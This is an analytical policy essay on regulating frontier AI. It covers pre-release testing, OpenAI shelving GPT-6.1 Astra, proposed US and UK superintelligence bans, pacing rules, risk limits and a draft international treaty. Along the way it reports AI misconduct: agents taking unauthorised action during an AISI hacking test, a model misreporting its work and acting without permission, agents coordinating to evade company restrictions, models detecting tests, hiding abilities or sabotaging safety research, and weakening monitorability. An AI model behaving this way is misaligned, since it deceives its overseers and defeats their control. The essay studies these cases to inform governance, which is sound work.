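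### Harm before release

A test at the point of release may come too late, or never happen if a model is only used internally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a model that Anthropic described in August as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and intended only for internal use. Some of the worst problems may begin with internal use, since companies use their models to help build and check the next ones. A model that sabotaged safety research could make its successors less safe in ways that were hard to trace.

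Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated frontier AI company would sabotage safety work. They also studied whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. AISI later applied an expanded version of the evaluation to pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

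Testing can itself cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on July 28. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four other breaches to one outside partner's evaluations, which a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found the fourth, which happened in January, after it had reported the first three. A law that required more tests without setting rules for containing them could lead to more such incidents.

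### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also block its own model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short of the company's safety standard. It had been due out in October and was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it had regressed in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

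OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that tests can stop a model when a company takes them seriously, but weaker evidence that companies will do so when it would hurt their business. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. A company whose only strong model had failed would face much more pressure to interpret the result as ambiguous.

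A legally binding test would apply the same rule to both companies and take the final decision away from the company that stood to lose money. It would also need a fixed standard. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, and a model judged that way might pass just because the previous one was bad.

The law might still have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Lying about unfinished work and overstepping permission are much less serious than the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the FRONTIER Act is concerned with. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability Critical and released the model with stronger protections against misuse. In September it sold that model while withholding its successor for unreliable conduct. Both decisions may have been right, but a statute would have to specify which test results require better safeguards and which should block a release.

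The stop was also short-lived in practice, since OpenAI released the more advanced GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, in November. The delay was useful if the newer model had fixed the faults, but achieved little if the model had only learned to do better on the tests. Outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

### Who should run the tests

Developers have the best access to their models. They can inspect a model's internal signals and every version saved during training, and they hold records that no outsider could assemble. Anthropic, for example, scanned about 481 million transcripts when it widened its search for breaches. Developers also know their own models well enough to get the best performance out of them. But a developer loses money when its model fails a test, and may look less hard for trouble if a bad result could lead to a legal ban.

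Government institutes have no product to sell, and AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It built the Zero Energy network with a private security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even so, the July incident shows that public ownership doesn't guarantee careful testing. AISI has also tested pre-release Claude models through a collaboration with Anthropic. An institute that depends on such cooperation has a reason not to upset the company, and a legal right of access would remove that reason. Results can also come out late. AISI finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before the release but published the results about two weeks after it.

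Private auditors can recruit specialists faster than a ministry and sell their services to several companies, which lets them compare models. A regulator could give them less reason to be lenient by assigning them to companies and collecting the fees itself, instead of letting each company choose its own auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would. The auditors' own systems would also need inspecting, given the breaches traced to Anthropic's outside partner.

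Developers should run most of the tests, and a government body with full access should repeat the important ones and decide how to act on the results. That body would need enough skilled staff to notice when a developer had chosen an easy test. Private auditors could help but shouldn't make the final decision.

### Making a test harder to fool

Supporters of binding tests accept many of these problems and propose ways around them. A developer could test a model at intervals during training, before anyone in the company used it for real work. OpenAI now requires a model to pass alignment tests before internal use. Such tests would catch some dangers sooner, but a law would also have to require retesting after a developer trained the model further or gave it powerful tools.

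Better *elicitation*, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, would reduce false passes. According to techUK, a trade association summarising an AISI report, the software built around a model to help it carry out tasks remains a major source of improvement. Models also need enough time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded more than half of them as failures. Elicitation helps much less with alignment tests, because more time and better tools don't reveal how a model would behave if it thought nobody was looking.

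A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one would put the burden of proof on the developer. A company whose model recognised most tests as tests would have to explain why the model would still behave well outside them, and officials could refuse approval if the explanation was poor. But a persuasive argument can be wrong, and a regulator with less expertise than the company may miss the mistake.

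Governments could also treat a test as one trigger among several. The Institute for Security and Technology considers tests before release necessary but wants the main control to come from gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. As an invented example, suppose a law blocked any model that failed either of two independent tests, and each test wrongly passed 25% of dangerous models and wrongly failed 10% of safe ones. Together, the tests would wrongly pass about 6% of dangerous models and wrongly fail 19% of safe ones. But if a model detected both tests, their errors would not be independent, and the second test might add very little.

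Live monitoring avoids some of this because it covers real use, but it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This strengthens the case for including triggers that don't depend on a model's behaviour under observation, such as the size of a training run. It also means a law should let officials act on a confirmed breach even when the model has passed every test.

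## Bans, pauses and slower development

Since tests can miss a dangerous model, some legislators and campaigners want governments to stop or slow development of the most advanced AI without waiting for a model to fail a test. Their proposals differ most in what would end them. A *ban* is permanent or lasts until a strict condition is met. A *pause* ends on a set date or when a less demanding condition is met, such as a new regulator being ready to operate. *Pacing* lets progress continue, but more slowly.

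Suppose developers working at full speed would build a dangerous system in two years. A ban would forbid them to build it at all. A two-year pause would delay it until four years from now, as would a pacing rule that halved the speed of progress, assuming chips and methods didn't improve during the pause. The pause would give safety researchers two years to study today's models before development resumed at its old speed, while the pacing rule would give them twice as long as usual to study each new generation.

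### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license advanced AI after the pause.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan they announced, included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The introduced text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions add any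 system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, and "undermining" is loose enough that it might cover a model that wrote very effective propaganda.

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses, so it would affect every leading developer. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That end point would be easier to recognise than the one for Sanders's data centre moratorium, but politicians would control when it came. A president could prolong the pause by leaving senior posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. A deadlock over appointments could also prolong it without anyone intending to.

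After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The other American bills generally don't require such a licence. The deployment requirement alone would not cover a prototype like the one OpenAI never meant to release, but officials would have seen a plan for it before development.

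It is less clear how the bill would treat *precursor* abilities, which suggest that a system is approaching superintelligence. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with such abilities, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. But Stan reports that the bill's official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. If any one of these abilities triggered a ban, the law would probably prohibit many existing models, since deception is common. If they were only warnings, the department could supervise the removal of the ability, as the sponsors proposed for models that resist shutdown or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. It would then have to determine whether a model had lost the ability or learned to hide it.

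Individuals who broke the ban or the pause, or tried to evade them, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face forced dissolution, a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

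### Hard cases for the definition

The libertarian magazine Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw products people already use, because the sponsors themselves describe existing AI as having the traits the bill would ban. Whether that is right depends on how a court would read the bill's comparison with human performance.

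Suppose a hypothetical model outperforms the average adult on 85 of 100 listed tasks, a specialist on 55, and the best person alive on 15. Under the September 3 wording, it would almost certainly be superintelligent, because even 55 tasks make a broad range. Under the introduced wording, it is superintelligent if "human" means an average adult or a specialist, but not if it means the best person alive. The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of human comparison. If officials dropped ten of the programming tasks as near-duplicates, the model's score against specialists would fall to 45 out of 90, which is half rather than "most".

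A department could settle this by publishing a list of tasks and a standard of comparison, but a developer could then keep a model weak at enough tasks to stay legal. A system that beat every expert at hacking, persuasion and AI research but failed at most other tasks would be legal under the comparison with human performance, and it might be much more dangerous than a system with more even abilities. The bill separately bans any system able to disempower humanity, but nobody can test that ability directly, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from simulations and expert opinion.

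A model that designs proteins better than any biologist but can do nothing else isn't superintelligent under either version, because one science is neither a broad range of domains nor most of them. The pause would not affect it either if it took less than 10^25 operations to train. But its skill could help someone design a biological weapon, which is one of the precursor abilities. Whether the model had that ability would depend on how much help counts, and on whether officials compared its user with an expert with a good library or an amateur with nothing. A model that was superhuman only at AI research is an even harder case, because it might design the system the law forbids. The bill might cover such a model through the precursor of self-modification, if improving a successor counts as modifying oneself.

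The September 3 definition included harmless models that could easily be modified to become harmful. Stan's account of the introduced text doesn't mention this clause. Without it, a developer could publish the weights of a model just below the threshold and leave strangers to do the last week of training, but the clause could also send the developer to prison for something others might do. It would also need a measure of "easily". Anyone can change a prompt, but a week of further training on 16 H100s is easy for a small firm and out of reach for most individuals. A sensible rule might count a modification as easy if it takes less than a set amount of money or compute, but that amount would need regular revision because better methods reduce what the same modification requires.

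This ambiguity does more harm in a criminal law than in a reporting requirement. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it forbids, and an engineer who faces 20 years in prison would reasonably stay far below any uncertain limit. Some supporters may welcome that caution, but the law would also deter work that Congress had not chosen to ban.

### The Superintelligence Statement and a British bill

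The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in the text of the data centre bill, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Its supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Congress can repeal any statute, so in practice even a permanent ban lasts only until a majority wants to end it. The Statement sets out what evidence should persuade a future government to lift a ban, but it gives no way to measure either of its conditions. If 70% of AI researchers thought that superintelligence would be safe and 30% thought it would kill everyone, some people would call that a consensus and others would call it reckless to proceed. The Statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether the conditions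 have been met. A campaign statement can leave these questions open, but a law that copied it would need a body to certify that both conditions held.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the draft with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as a step towards an international agreement. The bill has little chance of becoming law. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual MPs rarely pass, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support this one but is exploring narrower measures on risks to national security.

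The British definition, in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, depends on the harm a system could do rather than on a comparison with human intelligence. A system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes almost the same words from the bill that Sobel introduced. This wording is better at excluding systems that are brilliant but harmless, but it could also cover some that few people would call superintelligent, such as a hacking model that could shut down police and military networks but was bad at everything else. GPT-6 Astra, which is already on sale, has broken into a hardened simulated network, so a prosecutor could at least argue that it qualifies.

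| System | September 3 summary | Introduced US text, as reported | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats specialists in many fields but fails in others | Probably banned | Banned if it wins in "most" fields | Legal unless it could overcome the authorities |
| Superhuman in one science | Legal unless it could disempower humanity | Legal unless it counts as a precursor | Legal unless it could overcome the authorities |
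| Harmless until modified | Banned if the modification is easy | Unclear | Unclear; releasing it might recklessly help someone build a banned system |
| Superhuman hacker, weak elsewhere | Banned only if it could disempower humanity | As before, or if it counts as a precursor | Possibly banned |

The draft's rules on precursors would affect companies much sooner than its ban on superintelligence itself. They cover four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A skill counts only if the model can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Deliberately trying to produce a material improvement in one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, which is a crime under the draft. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would call it a meaningful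 increase, however far the model still is from superintelligence. In effect, the draft would freeze the four skills near their present level. A security firm that trained a model to break into its clients' networks with their permission would risk prosecution, because the same skill works without permission and intended benefits are no defence.

The draft would also forbid automated AI research, meaning work in which an AI system materially influences the aims, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage. This closes a gap in the American definition, which misses a model that is superhuman only at AI research. But a company might comply by having an employee click "approve" at every stage. The draft's definition of the four skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such clause for research.

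An individual could face life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with an annual turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £2 billion plus about £2.7 million a day. The law would apply if a substantial part of the work, including technical or organisational steps, took place in the United Kingdom. A company that designed a model in London could therefore commit an offence even if it trained the model on chips in Texas, but work done wholly abroad would be legal.

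The draft doesn't cap training compute, but large suppliers would have to record who uses it and for what. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill was approaching a level that endangered national security, even if the company had broken no rule. Inspectors could also test a model while forbidding its developer to watch or to keep the detailed results, which would make it harder for the developer to train the next model to pass.

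### The innovation objection

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposed the American bill on the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical discoveries and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026). The sponsors had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so Castro was responding to the broader definition in the summary.

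Casar answered three weeks later that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he too was excited about "medical breakthroughs". His answer is true of existing models and of specialised ones below 10^25 operations, but not of a new general model that is better at medical research than its predecessors, which is the kind of system Castro had in mind. The pause would delay some benefits, and the sponsors need to show that the danger justifies the delay.

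Their evidence is mainly the incidents of 2026 and the companies' own statements. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Casar added that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". These facts make a good case for a regulator with the power to stop a model, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because they would no longer support a ban if a government learned to prevent such breaches.

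The value of the lost benefits, called *B* in the comparison with *p* × *H*, also differs greatly between a pause and a ban. A one-year pause gives up roughly a year of the benefits that better models would bring. A permanent ban gives up for ever any benefits that only superintelligence could provide. To justify that, a supporter has to think the danger is extremely large or the benefits are unobtainable. Sobel thinks they are unobtainable. He argues in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligence built with anything resembling today's methods, and that it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. If he is right, *B* is close to zero while those methods remain in use. But his argument doesn't rule out superintelligence built by different and safer methods, so it supports a conditional ban like the Statement's better than a permanent one.

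Some people who worry about AI object to the ban for this reason. One is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

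### Pauses that wait for others

A pause can be *unilateral*, taking effect whatever other countries or companies do, or *conditional*, beginning only if they stop too. Counting supporters of both together makes support for pausing look much wider than it is.

A 2023 open letter, signed by more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No such pause followed. The Sanders–Casar bill, proposed three years later, would impose an immediate pause on American developers regardless of what China did, and would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries.

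Company leaders have been more guarded. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did the same. Neither man offered to stop first, and a leader who expects others to continue can make such a promise without expecting to act on it. If every company makes the same promise, they can all keep it while none of them slows down. Hassabis's condition is especially demanding because it requires verifying that the others have paused.

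Requiring a pause to be truly global could also block one that was good enough. If "global" means every country, a state with hardly any AI chips could hold up the pause by refusing to join. If it means the countries able to train frontier models, an agreement between the United States and China would meet most of the requirement. A US law can meet part of it without a treaty by binding all American developers at once, which leaves only foreign ones. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He also said that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair argument for compulsion, but it doesn't address developers abroad.

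In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, rather than a pause itself. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 28. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. Signatories could want the option to slow down while disagreeing about when, or whether, to use it.

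| Call | What it asks for now | What it leaves for later | Does it depend on other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | A pause of at least six months, imposed by governments if necessary | What follows the pause | It wants all key actors included |
| Sanders–Casar bill | An immediate pause by law, then licensing | International agreements | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A globally coordinated way to pause | Using it | Yes |
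| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Deciding to slow down | Yes |
| Hassabis and Amodei, early 2026 | Nothing | Pausing or slowing down | Yes |

Companies have also made promises to stop that do not depend on what their rivals do. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models, delay deploying them, or both, if the technology outran its safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" in similar circumstances, and Meta said it would "stop development". The sponsors complained on September 3 that none of these companies had taken meaningful steps to honour such promises. That was a little harsh, since OpenAI had already interrupted training after the Hugging Face breach. Later that month, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But in each case the company itself decided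 whether the condition held and when it could start again.

### Four ways to pace American companies

*Pacing the Frontier* left open how a government would slow development. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways to do it. The group, which had published Plan A the month before, spent most of a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest rule and move to better but harder ones as the government learned to enforce them.

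The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those for internal use. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. The companies would keep earning money but couldn't train anything. They could still prepare for the end of the pause by storing up training data, and human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The pause is proposed as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation.

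The next two rules are alternatives. One divides each company's compute between permitted uses, and the other restricts which models may help with AI research. The last rule limits how much risk each company may create, and the authors think it would be the best if officials could run it well.

### Dividing a company's compute

Under the suggested split, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for research and training that make models more capable.

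Under the rule, a company with 700,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, would use 490,000 for customers, 175,000 for published safety research and 35,000 for capability research. If it used all 700,000 for one training run, it could reach 10^27 FLOP in 17 days. With 35,000, the run would take about 11 months and leave nothing for experiments. The real slowdown would be less than twentyfold, because no company spends all its compute on training. If the company had been using half its chips for capability research, the rule would leave it with a tenth as many for that work.

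The safety research would also teach the company something about making models more capable. The authors assume in their modelling that this is worth another 5% of its compute, which doubles the effective share to 10%. Because the rule sets percentages, the amount of compute each share represents grows whenever the company buys chips. If its stock doubled every nine months, as the world's has, the 5% share would equal the whole original stock in a little over three years. Officials would have to lower the percentage over time to keep the same restraint. The authors want the government to measure frontier capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

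The publication requirement is meant to make the rule easier to enforce. Much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than an inspector which one it is pursuing. If the company has to publish its code and results, an inspector only needs to check that it has done so. Publication also discourages the company from using this compute for capability research, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But if everything must be public, safety researchers may avoid experiments on the company's best models for fear of revealing how they work, which would make their results less useful. The proposal would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and raise the share to 25% if the arrangement improved safety more than capability.

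A company could also exploit the customers' 70% by having a friendly outside firm use its models to generate training data, then buying the data back. To prevent this, the proposal would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data and logs. It would place auditors inside the companies, with about the same access as a privileged employee, to check compliance.

### The nine-month lag

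The alternative to splitting compute would bar companies from using a model to conduct or assist AI research until nine months after it finished training. A model completed on January 1 could start helping to build its successors on October 1. In the meantime, the company could sell it to the public.

The rule is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose a company needs three months to build a new model with the help of the last. Without the rule, it could build eight generations in two years. With the rule, each generation would take 12 months, nine of waiting and three of work, so the company could build two. If AI contributes little to research, the rule would slow research very little, because a model nine months old is nearly as useful as a new one. The authors think that people who doubt the feedback loop could therefore accept the rule.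 The rule would also delay the arrival of a model capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends.

An auditor would have to decide what counts as AI research. Writing code for a company's billing system presumably doesn't, but improving the software that schedules its chips might make training faster. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be useful, but companies would try to stretch them. The date a model finished training could be just as contentious, because developers often keep training a model after its release. If each update restarted the nine months, a company could never use a model it kept up to date, but if updates didn't count, it could use a model with improvements made last week. The authors admit they have not evaluated limits on using AI for AI research as thoroughly as their main proposals.

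### A limit of 1% a month

One proposal is to eventually regulate risk directly instead, because slowing down development reduces it only indirectly. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from people. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month.

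The figure comes from an illustration. The authors suppose that developers at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. They suppose that good regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If *r* is the monthly risk from each company, *n* the number of companies and *m* the number of months, and the risks are independent:

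total risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*n* × *m*)

With three companies at 1% a month for 18 months, the total is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%, close to the 40% target. But the total depends on how long the dangerous period lasts, and regulation would probably lengthen it. At 1% a month for 30 months, the total would rise to about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6%. A government should therefore set a budget for the whole period and work out the monthly limit from that.

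The authors acknowledge that a 40% chance of catastrophe is an extraordinary thing for a law to permit, and they contrast their limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But they argue that even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve while AI was improving so fast. Someone who accepts their numbers has a strong reason to prefer a longer pause or a ban, provided other countries could be brought in.

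Nobody has a tested way of producing the risk estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. The average is 1.3%, so the company must stop or become safer, although two of the three thought it was within the limit. Only the catastrophe itself could show which of them was right. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A fixed split of compute is harder to abuse because it applies equally to everyone and an inspector can count chips.

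A risk limit has the advantage of rewarding the right response to a particular danger. If a company caught its model trying to make the next one loyal to itself, slowing down would help a little, but withdrawing the model would help much more. A risk limit would give the company a reason to withdraw it, and to choose safer but less efficient designs. A fixed split of compute adds most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas the authors most want to slow the later stages, when mistakes would do more harm and AI could do more of the safety work.

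They were confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI fully automates coding, which the team's median forecasts in August placed between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to start it immediately, partly because their forecasts for that milestone differed, but all supported an immediate trial at a moderate level. Their first choice was to require companies to spend between 5% and 20% of their compute on published safety research, because the rules on what companies must publish would take practice to get right.

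## What a treaty would say and why rivals might sign or refuse

A treaty could bind both American and Chinese developers. It would have to specify its members' obligations, who can belong, who makes decisions, what happens when a member cheats, and how its terms can be changed or ended. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers all of this in fifteen articles, only one of which sets out the compute cap.

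### Duties, members and votes

Each member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. Members would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

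The draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Member states would have to monitor some of this research and forbid the rest, and they could not fund, teach or publish forbidden work. Research on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

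The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body led by a director-general would handle daily business, and either country could veto its decisions. If a researcher published a method that cut the compute needed for training to a tenth, the director-general could lower the cap that day, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

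Other countries could join and might sit in on the council's debates, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Their main reward for joining would be access to AI chips, which members could buy for monitored use and sellers would normally have to refuse to outsiders. The authors expect chip access and pressure from the two powers to bring in nearly every country. That may be optimistic about countries like France or India, which would be accepting limits that the United States and China could rewrite without them.

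Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. One proposal is to copy the existing arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but allows inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Sanctions, force and withdrawal

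A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. But since the council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The draft therefore also lets members act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

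That promise is hard to believe when the target is a nuclear power. The cited precedents, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, were against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war whatever the treaty's terms. Force might make smaller states comply, but the United States and China would comply only if each preferred the treaty to a race.

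Only the council could amend the treaty, although all members would attend a review conference every three years. The treaty would have no end date, but a member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a formula taken from nuclear treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. The authors found no real precedent for that condition, and a government determined to race would probably ignore it. They mention a stronger option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

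### The costs and a gradual start

The authors concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, could hold unrivalled power. That argument applies only if somebody can control it, which the authors think is unlikely with today's methods.

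Because no government is ready to sign, the draft comes with a hypothetical path in six stages:

1. The United States and China declare that they won't be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs.
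3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Members work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it.

The early stages would be much easier to agree on than the treaty itself. A channel for warnings would also be useful even if the later stages never happened. But no limit on training would apply until the fourth stage.

### When the limits should end

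A treaty can end because it has achieved its purpose or because a member wants to leave before then. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies what would count as achieving its purpose, and their rules on ending mainly cover members that want to leave.

This omission could be serious for AI, because governments might accept the same limit for different reasons. One might fear losing control of AI, and another might fear mass unemployment. If there is later good evidence that researchers can control advanced systems, the first government will want to lift the limit, but the second will want to keep it until countries have a way to support people who lose their jobs. Before lifting the limits, Scher and colleagues would require a record of solving alignment problems over several years, strong controls on misuse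 and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to build advanced AI. They add that leaders may also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power first. Each extra purpose gives the treaty more supporters at the start but makes it harder to end.

The most accurate test of whether it is safe to proceed is hard to agree on. A panel of experts could judge progress in safety, but a government might reject its verdict or weigh the dangers differently. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, since it would only show that the models allowed under the treaty were safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an accident.

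Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A government that wanted to resume development could therefore wait five years and refuse to agree. Under the draft treaty, disagreement would leave the limits in place. That is safer if ending the limits too early would be fatal, but it could make governments afraid to join.

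The two proposals also differ on how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. Finke suggests four months instead of 12, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then respond before a country outside the treaty caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

### What nuclear treaties and the Montreal Protocol limited

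| Agreement | What it limited | How visible that was | What members gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Detectable from abroad; the treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect | Less fallout and some restraint on rivals |
| NPT, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Inspectors now monitor more than 700 declared facilities | Fewer nuclear-armed states and access to civilian nuclear technology |
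| START I, 1991 | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and shared data from missile tests | Matching cuts by the rival |
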